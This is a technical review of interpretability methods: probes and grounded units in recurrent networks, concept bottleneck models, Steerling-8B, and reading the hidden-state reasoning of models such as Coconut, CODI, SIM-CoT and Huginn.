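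They measured the concept's presence and its influence separately:

$$\text{presence} = \frac{(h_t - h_{t-24}) \cdot v}{\lVert h_t - h_{t-24} \rVert} \qquad \text{influence} = \nabla_h F \cdot v$$

Presence measures how closely the change in the hidden state over the past 24 hours aligns with the concept's direction. Influence measures how much the predicted risk $F$ would change if the hidden state moved slightly in that direction. A concept can have high presence but no influence.

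For antibiotics, which stood in for bacterial infection, the classifier was 61% to 65% accurate, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. A permutation test, which repeats the training with randomly shuffled labels, showed that this result was very unlikely to be due to chance. But a trace based on a classifier that is wrong more than a third of the time would be of little use to a doctor.

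The classifiers for the patient's sex were no better than chance. Mincu and colleagues caution that this does not prove the network ignores sex, since they may have chosen the wrong hours or too varied a group of patients. They also warn that a user can make the opposite error by adjusting the examples until the expected concept appears.

### A network that plans its moves

Researchers have examined in unusual detail one recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Training rewarded the network for solving puzzles but did not instruct it to plan.

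Its hidden state has the same layout as the board. Each of its three LSTM layers has 32 numbers for every square, and the same weights apply at every square. A *channel* is the map formed by one of these numbers across the whole board, so there are 96 channels. The network updates its state three times before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers at that square in one layer. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games with different puzzles. Probes on the hidden state did far better than probes on the raw board.

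The predictions, plotted as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the network had to wait five turns before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, even though the board didn't change. The probes were therefore tracking a plan as the network improved it.

To test whether the plan affects play, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's directions to the hidden state to discourage the short route and encourage the long one:

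| Layer | Player takes the long route | Same, with random directions | Box takes the long route | Same, with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between sets, so this control is worth running. The probe's directions did much better in every comparison.

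Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, set a harder test with difficult standard puzzles and changes at arbitrary moments. They used the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - w \cdot h)$$

The box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the state through this probe redirected the box in 49.3% of cases. Some failures were sensible, because the new direction would have trapped the box. Trying all three other directions, and counting a success if any of them worked, raised the figure to 82.5%.

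The probe for the player's own direction had an F1 score of 72.3%, not far below the box probe's 86.4%, but using it to change the player's move produced the intended direction in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% if any change of direction counted. Someone who judged the probes only by their predictions would have expected both to work for controlling the network. Bush and colleagues got much better results for the player's route, probably because their puzzles were simpler and they repeated the change at every step.

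In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 59 that represent planned movement. A high value in a "right" channel at a given square means that a box or the player will move right from there. Training supplied no labels for these directions.

This made it possible to follow how the weights build a plan. The network first marks short stretches of path next to the boxes and targets. It then extends them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase it. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

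Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and to a random 37 of the path channels by 41.3%. The path channels were also better controls than the probes:

| | Move changed through the probe | Move changed through the channels |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 82.5% | 86.3% |
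| Direction of the player | 20.7% | 53.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to how probes learn. A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict the label, including channels that only correlate with the plan. Changing the state along the probe's direction therefore changes those channels too.

Named units could appear in this network without grounding partly because of its design, which ties every hidden number to a known square, so training only had to add the direction. The design of a GRU that reads hospital notes doesn't tie its hidden numbers to anything known. Even in Sokoban, there was no single unit for each concept. Three channels stood for pushing a box up and six for pushing it down, some for the next few moves and others for later ones. Another 21 channels had no clear meaning.

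### When no straight line will do

All these probes are linear or nearly so, and a linear probe can find a concept only if the network represents it as a direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read a sequence of symbols and repeat it. The smallest networks stored the symbol at each position by magnitude rather than direction, using a different scale for each position.

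A single number is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a unit stores two symbols, each +1 or −1, as the first plus a tenth of the second:

| First symbol | Second symbol | Value of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.9 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| +1 | +1 | 1.1 |

A linear probe with a cut-off at 0 always identifies the first symbol. It can identify the second in at most three out of four cases, because the second symbol's two values alternate down the column and no single cut-off separates them. The information is still there, since subtracting the first symbol and multiplying the remainder by ten recovers the second exactly.

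Csordás and colleagues learned the scale for each position and used it to replace individual symbols, which confirmed that the small GRUs work in a similar way. Larger GRUs did store the symbols along directions. Copying symbols is very different from reading medical notes, but lack of space may matter there too, since a 128-unit GRU has to track 5,000 diagnosis and procedure codes. A more flexible probe could find such information, but it would be less clear whether the network or the probe had computed it.

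### The grounded trace beside an ordinary one

Vani and colleagues (2017) made the only direct comparison between a grounded trace and an ordinary network's running estimate. They applied the GRU's output layer after every word instead of only after the last one. This layer is in effect a set of linear probes trained together with the network. They then coloured the words of two discharge summaries by whether each word raised or lowered the estimate.

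One excerpt concerns dorsopathies, or disorders of the back. The patient has a slipped disc above an earlier spinal fusion and has come for surgery. In the grounded network, the belief rises mainly at the mention of the disc and "lumbar spondylosis", a form of wear in the lower spine. The other excerpt concerns coagulation defects. After an operation, the patient needs plasma and platelets, becomes "increasingly coagulopathic" and then goes into ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm. The grounded network's belief rises at the transfusions and the remark about clotting.

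The GRU's belief also rises somewhat at these phrases, but according to Vani and colleagues, it rises about as much at loosely related words such as "fibrillation", and at some that seem irrelevant, such as "patient". They conclude that the grounded network gives a sharper signal that is easier to interpret.

Each excerpt also gives each network a score, probably its final prediction, although the paper does not explain it. For dorsopathies, the grounded network scored 0.743 and the GRU 0.464. For coagulation defects, the GRU scored slightly higher, 0.421 against 0.404, even though the grounded network's trace was clearer.

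Two examples that the researchers chose themselves, with no ratings from doctors, are weak evidence. The difference in scales may also have made the grounded network look better. Its trace shows the raw unit, from −1 to 1, while the GRU's shows a probability from 0 to 1. For a rare diagnosis, evidence that changes the grounded unit a lot barely changes a probability. Unless the researchers adjusted the colours for this, the grounded trace would look more vivid even if both networks had responded identically.

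A fairer comparison would convert both traces to log-odds and use several hundred notes in which coders have marked the evidence, such as those in *MDACE*. It would measure the share of each trace's total rise that falls on marked words. It would also include probes trained on the GRU's state at many points in the text, since the output layer learned only from the state at the last word of each shortened note.

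### When to probe and when to build in

Probing is the obvious choice when the network already exists and retraining it would be expensive or impossible. It doesn't change the network's accuracy, and a team can add a concept later without retraining. It can also show what a network has learned on its own, as with soil moisture and the Sokoban plans, and researchers use it for the same reason on language models that reason in hidden states. But probing doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, since a probe for the onset of a disease needs the same step labels as a grounded unit.

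Grounding works better when there are many concepts and users want to correct them. A hidden state with 128 numbers has room for at most 128 directions at right angles to one another, so the probe directions for 5,000 medical codes must overlap. Correcting one diagnosis by moving the state along its probe direction $w_i$ changes the score of another, with direction $w_j$, in proportion to $w_i \cdot w_j$. In a grounded network, overwriting one unit leaves the other grounded units unchanged, at least until the network reads the next word.

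Building the concept in also makes sense if remembering it does little to help the network with its main task. Lambrechts and colleagues found that such information fades, and a later probe cannot recover what the hidden state no longer holds. They suggest, but did not test, a compromise that adds a term to the training loss to reward the hidden state for containing the correct belief. The concept would then have to be present, though not in any particular unit.

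It makes sense for a team with a working GRU and a short list of common diagnoses to fit linear probes first, with the raw-input control, and then to change the state along each probe's direction and watch the output. If the probes predict well but these changes don't affect the output, the team can use the probes to monitor the network but not to correct it. If the probes fail on diagnoses that the notes clearly state, the team should try a more flexible probe before concluding that the information is missing and building a new network.

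## How concept bottleneck models differ

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from the input and makes its decision from those predictions alone, so a team building a new network can use named concepts without storing them in the network's memory. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. In one task, the model grades the severity of arthritis from a knee X-ray. It first estimates ten things a radiologist would look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then calculates the grade from those ten numbers. An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from the image.

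### From input to concepts to decision

The model has two parts:

$$\hat{c} = g(x) \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The function $g$ turns the input $x$ into one prediction for each concept, and $f$ turns these predictions into the decision $\hat{y}$. To convert an ordinary network, the designer resizes one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adds a loss on those units. The training data must include the true concepts $c$ as well as the correct decision $y$. The total loss is

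$$L = L_{\text{decision}}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_j L_j(\hat{c}_j, c_j)$$

where the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept labels.

In *joint* training, $g$ and $f$ minimize this sum together. In *sequential* training, $g$ first learns to predict the concepts, and $f$ then learns to decide from $g$'s predictions, including their typical mistakes. In *independent* training, $f$ learns from the true concepts and receives $g$'s predictions only when the finished model is used.

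Koh and colleagues compared these methods on the knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The knee grades run from 0 to 3, and the table gives the root mean square error:

| Training | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |
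| Ordinary network, concepts as extra outputs | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to grade the X-rays, so the concepts contain most of the information needed to assign the grade. On the X-ray task, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

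A bound that Koh and colleagues derived for a simple linear case helps to explain this. With enough training data, the ratio of the independent model's avoidable error to the ordinary model's is at most

$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts, $d$ is the number of input values, and $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the decision. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and $r = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.1. The bound assumes that the decision depends on the input only through the listed concepts, which is rarely true of a hospital's list.

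The bottleneck model also predicted the concepts more accurately than linear probes on an ordinary network did. On the bird images, about 3% of its concept predictions were wrong, compared with 9% for the probes.

### Correcting one concept

Suppose a hospital model decides whether to refer a patient to a cardiologist. Its decision layer adds up two concept probabilities, $a$ for atrial fibrillation and $h$ for heart failure:

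$$\hat{y} = \sigma(3a + 2h - 2)$$

The note mentions that the patient's mother had atrial fibrillation, and the model wrongly attributes the diagnosis to the patient. A doctor sees the mistake and sets that concept to 0:

| | Model's prediction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.90 | 0 |
| Heart failure | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| Probability of referral | 71% | 14% |

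With a cut-off of 50%, this one correction reverses the decision. The doctor needs to know only whether this patient has atrial fibrillation, not how the model processes notes.

On the knee X-rays, replacing two of the ten predictions with the radiologist's values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when all ten were correct, since its decision layer had learned from true values. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other methods. A joint model with too little weight on the concept labels got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues corrected its predictions.

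The gains on the birds are probably overstated. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having them. A "corrected" wing colour is therefore the typical colour of the right species, which partly reveals the species the model is meant to predict. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) notes that the majority vote introduces artifacts into a benchmark that most later studies also use.

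### Fresh predictions and lasting memory

An X-ray model needs no memory because it receives the whole image at once. The simplest way to use a bottleneck on text is to put the concept layer on top of an ordinary GRU, so that $\hat{c}_t = g(h_t)$. The layer then recalculates every concept from the hidden state at each word. If the doctor sets atrial fibrillation to 0 at word 500, this changes the decision at word 500 but not the hidden state. At word 501 the layer reads a state that still contains the mistake, and the old prediction returns.

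A grounded unit is part of the hidden state, so a correction to it enters the next update and the rest of the network computes with the new value. Later words can still override the correction by supplying new evidence. The drawback is that the unit must store its concept in a readable form at every word, whereas the GRU under a concept layer can store the same information in any form.

The network of Vani and colleagues lacks the part of a bottleneck model that uses the concepts to make a further decision. Its concepts are diagnoses, and they are the final outputs, so they have no later decision to explain. If a doctor overwrites the atrial fibrillation unit after the last word, the network returns the doctor's answer.

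### Joining the two designs

A designer can add such a decision. Let $q_j$ be the probability that the readout formula gives for concept $j$ after the last word. The decision is then

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\sum_j w_j\, q_j + a\right)$$

with one weight $w_j$ per concept and a constant $a$. The grounded units serve as both memory and bottleneck: the trace shows how each belief developed, and the weights show what each belief contributed to the referral. Vani and colleagues did not test this version.

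The decision could use log-odds instead of probabilities. In the bird experiment, the joint model's error rate was 19.9% with log-odds and 22.4% with probabilities, but corrections worked better with probabilities. Probabilities are also easier to use, because a doctor can enter 0 or 1 directly.

If the decision also depends on the control units, they become a side channel. Suppose they also encoded the remark about the patient's mother and add 2.5 to the score. The model then gives a 97% probability of referral before the correction and 67% after it, so the patient still gets the referral even though the doctor has removed the reason for it. Koh and colleagues warn that any direct path from the input to the decision can cause this problem, because it may implicitly use the same concept.

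The control units can still influence the decision after the direct connection is removed, because they help to update every grounded unit. Suppose age affects referrals but is not on the list of concepts. Under joint training, the decision's loss pushes the control units to raise the atrial fibrillation unit slightly in older patients. That unit then also carries information about age, and this side channel is harder to see than the direct connection.

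Independent training removes this incentive. The recurrent network learns only the concepts and the decision layer learns only from their true values, so no error from the decision reaches the control units. But accuracy is lower when the concept list leaves out something important, such as age. It is then better to add age to the list, or to give the missing information its own channel and measure how much the decision depends on it.

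A correction made after the last word of the note takes full effect because the decision depends only on the grounded units. An earlier correction can fade unless the doctor holds the unit fixed.

### Concept layers for forecasts

*ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026) measures how much a model relies on such a separate channel. The model forecasts fine-particle pollution in Beijing from past readings, weather and other pollutants. A language model proposed the concepts, such as a "calm block" of consistently low wind, and wrote a short program to label each one, so nobody had to label the data by hand. The forecast uses the predicted concepts and a small unnamed channel. A penalty in the loss discourages the model from using that channel.

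They trained models with three penalty weights and then tested each with the unnamed channel switched off. The errors are in micrograms per cubic metre:

| Penalty on the unnamed channel | Error of the full model | Error with concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The most accurate model depends heavily on information that isn't tied to a named concept. At the strongest penalty, the channel carrying that information has little effect, and the error is about 21% higher than at the weakest penalty. Comparing only the full models would have favoured the one whose named concepts explain the least.

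In another test, Jiang and colleagues disabled the channel and replaced the predicted concepts. Using the opposite of every true label raised the error from 15.4 to 99.7, so the forecast depends on the concepts. But using the true labels also raised it, to 23.3. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's decimals distinguish degrees, such as "very cold" and "slightly cold", which a yes-or-no label can't do. If so, a measured concept such as the temperature itself would suit this task better. The result doesn't rule out that the decimals also carry unrelated information.

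van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, used concepts that fit almost any forecast. They divided one layer of a transformer into three parts. During training they encouraged one part to resemble the forecast of a simple linear model and another to resemble the hour of the day. The remaining part was free. They also removed the connection that normally carries information around the layer, since it would have let the model bypass the concepts.

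On electricity data, the similarity to the hour of the day, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.99 in one version and 0.77 in another. The similarity to the linear forecast was about 0.6 in both. This measure ignores rotation and scale, so even a high score links the concept to a group of numbers rather than to any single one.

The version with 0.77 responded better to correction. Van Sprang and colleagues gave the models timestamps that were wrong by up to 23 hours, then restored the right time only in the part for the hour. This brought the error almost back to its original level for every shift in the version with 0.77, but increased the error for small shifts in the version with 0.99. A close match between a unit and its concept therefore doesn't guarantee that an intervention will work. The linear model had a lower mean squared error than any of the transformers on four of the six datasets.

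### Concepts that recur in a video

*Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes a bottleneck for classifying videos. It cuts each video into short windows and scores how similar each window is to each phrase in a list, such as "bow" or "shoot". A vision–language model, which handles both images and text, proposed the phrases from training videos. Because the scores measure similarity, people do not label the concepts, and there are no true values to check the scores against.

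The model then updates each concept using only that concept's scores in other windows. This resembles a grounded network without control units, except that the model is a transformer and also uses later windows. A concept's value in the second window may therefore reflect something that happens in the tenth.

The largest version was 87.5% accurate on videos of people making breakfast, compared with 75.8% for a bottleneck that averaged each video over time. It was 40.4% accurate on a harder collection, with classes such as "putting something onto something", compared with 76.8% for a leading model without concepts.

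Keeping concepts separate accounts for part of this gap. Letting the concepts influence one another raised accuracy by up to 10.1 percentage points, which fits Vani and colleagues' finding that a grounded network needs control units. It also made the explanations worse. When a language model compared unlabeled explanations of both kinds, it rated those from separate concepts better in 67.3% of cases and the others better in 17.3%.

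Knab and colleagues checked whether their model uses the order of events. On artificial sequences that differed only in order, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 21.1% when they shuffled the windows, about the same as guessing. On real videos, shuffling lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points. The model can follow a sequence, but for most real videos it needs only to recognize what appears in them.

They also corrected concepts by hand in misclassified videos where the right class was among the model's top five predictions. Changing up to four concepts throughout a breakfast video repaired 80% of the errors, while changing up to four values in single windows repaired only 20%. A lasting correction evidently has much more effect than a momentary one, as it does when a doctor holds a grounded unit fixed instead of setting it once.

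### An unnamed remainder in a robot's world model

Of these systems, the closest to a grounded recurrent network is the one Balloch built for a simulated robot arm (*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, 2024). It extends Dreamer, in which an agent learns a world model and uses it to practise in imagined situations. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), Dreamer's state combines the hidden state of a recurrent network, usually a GRU or LSTM, with a random variable representing uncertainty about the current situation.

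Balloch placed a concept layer on top of this combined state. The concepts include which objects are in the scene and whether the robot has grasped one. Each concept has one vector for "present" and another for "absent", and the layer blends the two according to the concept's predicted probability. The blended vectors replace most of the original state as input to the parts of the model that predict the next image, predict the reward and choose the robot's actions. The recurrent memory still has no named units.

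The layer also has a remainder, which isn't tied to any named concept. Bird experts can list most of the features that distinguish species, but Balloch argues that nobody can list everything a robot may need to know about its surroundings. Even if "mug" is on the list, the robot may need to know whether the mug is visible or whether moving it earns the reward. Without a remainder, the world model would have to discard this information or mix it into the named concepts. An extra loss pushes the remainder away from the directions of the named concepts to make it less likely to duplicate them.

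The concept predictions were 91.9% accurate on average across 90 tasks in which the robot moves objects. This figure would be more informative alongside the base rates.

The main experiments tested how quickly the robot adapts when its task changes. The version with concept labels adapted better than the same architecture without them to a new target object and to objects that blocked or cleared its path. It had no clear advantage when only the starting positions changed, perhaps because none of the concepts described positions. The labels therefore seem to help the network preserve the information they describe. The results do not show whether correcting a concept would change the robot's behavior.

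### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, is the largest test of the idea so far. It is a transformer, not a recurrent network, and learns by filling in masked words. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an automatic system labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. The model also has about 101,000 discovered concepts, which had no labels in training, and a residual for whatever the concepts don't capture.

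*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version without the separate residual. At each position, the model calculates an activation between 0 and 1 for every concept, multiplies it by that concept's vector, and passes only the sum of these products to the output layer.

The labels say which concepts occur somewhere in a passage, but not where. To learn from them, the model combines its predictions $p_t$ for the individual tokens into a probability for the passage:

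$$P = 1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the passage has a probability of 0.84. A single clear mention is enough, so the other tokens can stay low. This might help a designer who has only end labels, but it works less well for long texts. In a note of 1,700 words, a probability of 0.001 at every word gives the whole note a probability of 0.82. The token probabilities also mark mentions of a concept, whereas a grounded unit accumulates evidence.

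The concept module contains 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs also trained models with and without concepts across a thousandfold range of computing power, which isolates the module's effect better than the benchmark comparison does. The concepts added a small penalty that stayed constant with scale.

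The larger models also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately. In earlier experiments by Ismail and colleagues, concept detection accuracy stayed flat as models grew. Both results contradict the fear that a larger network would represent its concepts less clearly.

A user can steer the model by changing an activation, but the edit affects only the output at that position. The transformer beneath the concept module keeps its unedited state and recalculates the activations for the next words. To suppress a concept throughout an answer, the user must repeat the edit at every position, as with a concept layer on top of a GRU.

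### Whether the concepts drive the output

Training on concept labels can make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no influence on its output. The ordinary network with concepts as extra outputs had the lowest error on the bird photographs. It also learned to predict wing colours and beak shapes, but Koh and colleagues point out that changing those predictions doesn't change the predicted species, because the network doesn't use them to classify the bird.

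Guide Labs' answer is the additive output layer. The model's score for the next word, $\ell_y$, is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and the residual:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(v_i \cdot W_y) + \rho_y$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of concept $i$, $v_i$ is its vector, $W_y$ contains the output weights for the word $y$, and $\rho_y$ is the residual's contribution. Suppose the word "court" has a score of 3.0, of which the concept "legal" contributes 1.8, "sports" 0.3, the discovered concepts 0.4 and the residual 0.5. Setting "legal" to 0 lowers the score to 1.2. In a model with "legal" as an extra output, the same change would leave the score at 3.0.

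Each concept's contribution is part of the calculation, which is a good answer to the objection that the concepts don't affect the output. It doesn't prove that a concept matches its name, because the sum would be just as exact if the "legal" vector also represented formal language. Guide Labs accepts this distinction and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

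The formula also doesn't guarantee that the named concepts contribute much to the predictions. Ismail and colleagues trained the discovered concepts to supply whatever the named ones lacked, so a model with poor labels could still write well. Jiang and colleagues tested their forecasts by switching off everything without a supervised name and measuring how much worse the predictions became, and the same test would be informative here.

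## Language models that reason in hidden states

When a transformer solves a problem in several steps, it usually writes the steps out as text, called a chain of thought, and uses that text as further input. Producing the text one word at a time is slow, but a person can read it. Since late 2024, researchers have trained language models that feed a hidden vector back into themselves instead of writing out the steps. This makes recurrence relevant again, along with the question of what the numbers in the vector mean.

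Coconut and CODI, two widely studied methods, add extra steps between the question and the answer. The transformer processes the question, and its final hidden vector becomes the next input in place of a word:

$$z_k = H(U_{k-1}) \qquad U_k = [U_{k-1}, z_k]$$

Here $U_0$ is the question as a sequence of vectors, and $H$ gives the transformer's final hidden vector at the last position. After a fixed number of hidden steps, often six, the model writes its answer. Coconut's training replaces written steps with hidden ones a few at a time. CODI trains one model to solve each problem both with written steps and with hidden steps, and moves the hidden vectors just before the two answers closer together.

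Looped models such as Huginn instead run the same layers several times before they produce each word. This recurrence adds depth at each position in the text rather than steps from one position to the next.

Unlike a GRU, all these models can also attend to earlier words, so they can answer without using the hidden steps at all.

### Tying each hidden step to a written one

The method closest to grounding comes from Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*. During training, a second language model, the decoder, receives one hidden vector and has to reproduce the matching step of a written solution. For a problem about a field of 120 watermelons, the first vector should yield "0.3 × 120 = 36" and the second "120 − 36 = 84". The loss adds up the decoder's errors over all the steps and combines them with the usual error on the answer:

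$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t} \ln p(y_{k,t} \mid z_k,\, y_{k,<t})$$

$$L = \lambda_{\text{step}}\, L_{\text{step}} + \lambda_{\text{ans}}\, L_{\text{ans}}$$

The symbol $y_{k,t}$ is word $t$ of written step $k$, and $y_{k,<t}$ is the earlier words of that step. The decoder receives neither the question nor the other hidden vectors, so it has to get the 0.3 and the 120 from $z_1$. The error flows back through the decoder into the main model, which learns to put this information in $z_1$. Wei and colleagues then remove the decoder, so it adds no computation when the model answers questions. The written steps come from about 385,000 problems that GPT-4 helped to generate. As in snapshot learning, existing text supplies the step labels.

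The loss doesn't force the vector to contain the result of a calculation. During training, the decoder receives the correct earlier words, so once it has "0.3 × 120 =", it could compute 36 without the vector.

The extra loss prevents a failure that Wei and colleagues found in Coconut. Accuracy generally rose from one hidden step to four, but with five, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. The average distance between hidden vectors was 4.21 in a failed model, compared with 28.34 in a successful one. The nearly identical vectors mostly encoded numbers and had lost the operators, so the model might have had 120 and 36 but no record of whether to add or subtract them. A loss on the answer alone does not require different steps to hold different information. With the decoder, identical vectors would give the same prediction for every step, so the loss would be high.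 Adding the decoder raised the average distance to 32.81.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Base model | Method | Without the decoder | With the decoder | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion | CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
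| Llama, 3 billion | CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion | CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

Accuracy rose in every row, but on the two largest models it stayed 8 to 9 points below written reasoning. On three other sets of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.6% for written reasoning.

Some of the gains may come from weak baselines. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested the released 1-billion-parameter models and measured 55.5% for CODI and 56.1% for SIM-CoT, a difference of about eight problems out of 1,319. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained CODI themselves and reached 56.0% without the decoder. Coconut's results on the same base model vary even more between studies, from 33.2% to 45.3%. The evidence that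 step labels prevent collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular accuracy gain.

With the 1-billion-parameter model, larger decoders of 3 and 8 billion parameters lowered accuracy to about 50%, which is worse than having no decoder. Wei and colleagues suggest that the smaller decoder works better because it starts as a copy of the main model and represents information in the same way.

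SIM-CoT ties a whole vector to a sentence, whereas grounding ties one number to one concept. In GPT-2 the vector has 768 numbers, and none of them has a name. A user also cannot trace a single concept, because the vector's content changes from problem to problem. The second hidden step is a subtraction for the watermelons and might be a multiplication for the next problem. Correcting a step is harder too. With grounding, a doctor can overwrite the atrial fibrillation unit. To change 36 to 40 in SIM-CoT's first hidden step, a user would need a new vector that encodes "0.3 × 120 = 40", but the decoder only translates from vectors to text. Leakage also remains possible, because the loss does not penalize extra information in the vector.

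*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) presents LOTUS, a model that gives each step of the solution a block of hidden positions and trains each position to predict one word or symbol through the model's own output layer. At 3 billion parameters, its accuracy on GSM8K was within 1 point of written reasoning, and its reasoning phase was 2.5 times as fast. Applying the output layer to the hidden vectors recovered most of the written steps. Reading the steps this way needs no separate decoder that could do part of the calculation, but each position is still a whole vector rather than a single unit, and the word it predicts depends on the problem.

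### Reading the steps without a decoder

Coconut and CODI have no loss that ties each hidden vector to a particular step, but people can often read intermediate results from the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a technique called the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its hidden vectors, to list the ten most likely words at each step. A program then started from the answer and searched backwards through the lists for a complete correct solution.

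When the models answered correctly, the program found such a solution in 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. When they answered wrongly, it found one in 24% to 36%. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists do hold information about the problem. However, the search could also use numbers from the question. Without them, the success rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, because their hidden vectors mostly held results. A reader who saw 36, 84 and 63 would have to work out how they are connected.

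Dilgren and Wiegreffe also devised a method for problems whose solution the reader doesn't know. They guess which calculation produced a decoded number, change one of the inputs in the question, and check whether the decoded number changes to match. For example, changing the number of watermelons in the field to 200 should change 36 to 60. For Coconut on GPT-2, this gave a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three checks had to succeed, and 67% when all three did. On the larger Llama model, the rate for Coconut was up to 49 percentage points lower. They warn that the good results may depend on training with written solutions.

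In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control model in the same way as Coconut but replaced the fed-back vectors with fixed learned ones, so no hidden vector passed from one step to the next. The correct intermediate results appeared in this model's word lists more often than in CODI's. A transformer can evidently calculate such results directly from the question, so their presence in the word lists alone does not show that a model carries them from step to step.

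Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, is harder to interpret. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to reply with only the answer. If it worked step by step, 17 should become a likely word in the early loops and 34 later. They tested this on 67 correctly solved problems with single-digit results. The intermediate and final results both quickly became more likely in the first few loops, with no clear delay between them.

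The results also depended on the layer and the decoding method. After the last layer of the loop, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while Huginn's own final layers decoded the same vector into digits. Someone who used only the logit lens would have concluded that the state held nothing about arithmetic.

Adding loops improved Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K without written reasoning only slightly, from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, after which it levelled off. With written reasoning, accuracy was 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking. Huginn may do little step-by-step work in its hidden state, in which case there is little reasoning there to read.

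*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of eight models, suggests that most looped models fix each word very early. In six of the models, 76% to 89% of the words in the answers were fixed after the first loop. Only Huginn fixed its words gradually, with 33% fixed after the first loop and 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. Two models with extra training for reasoning became worse at predicting the next word of the question as the loops went on.

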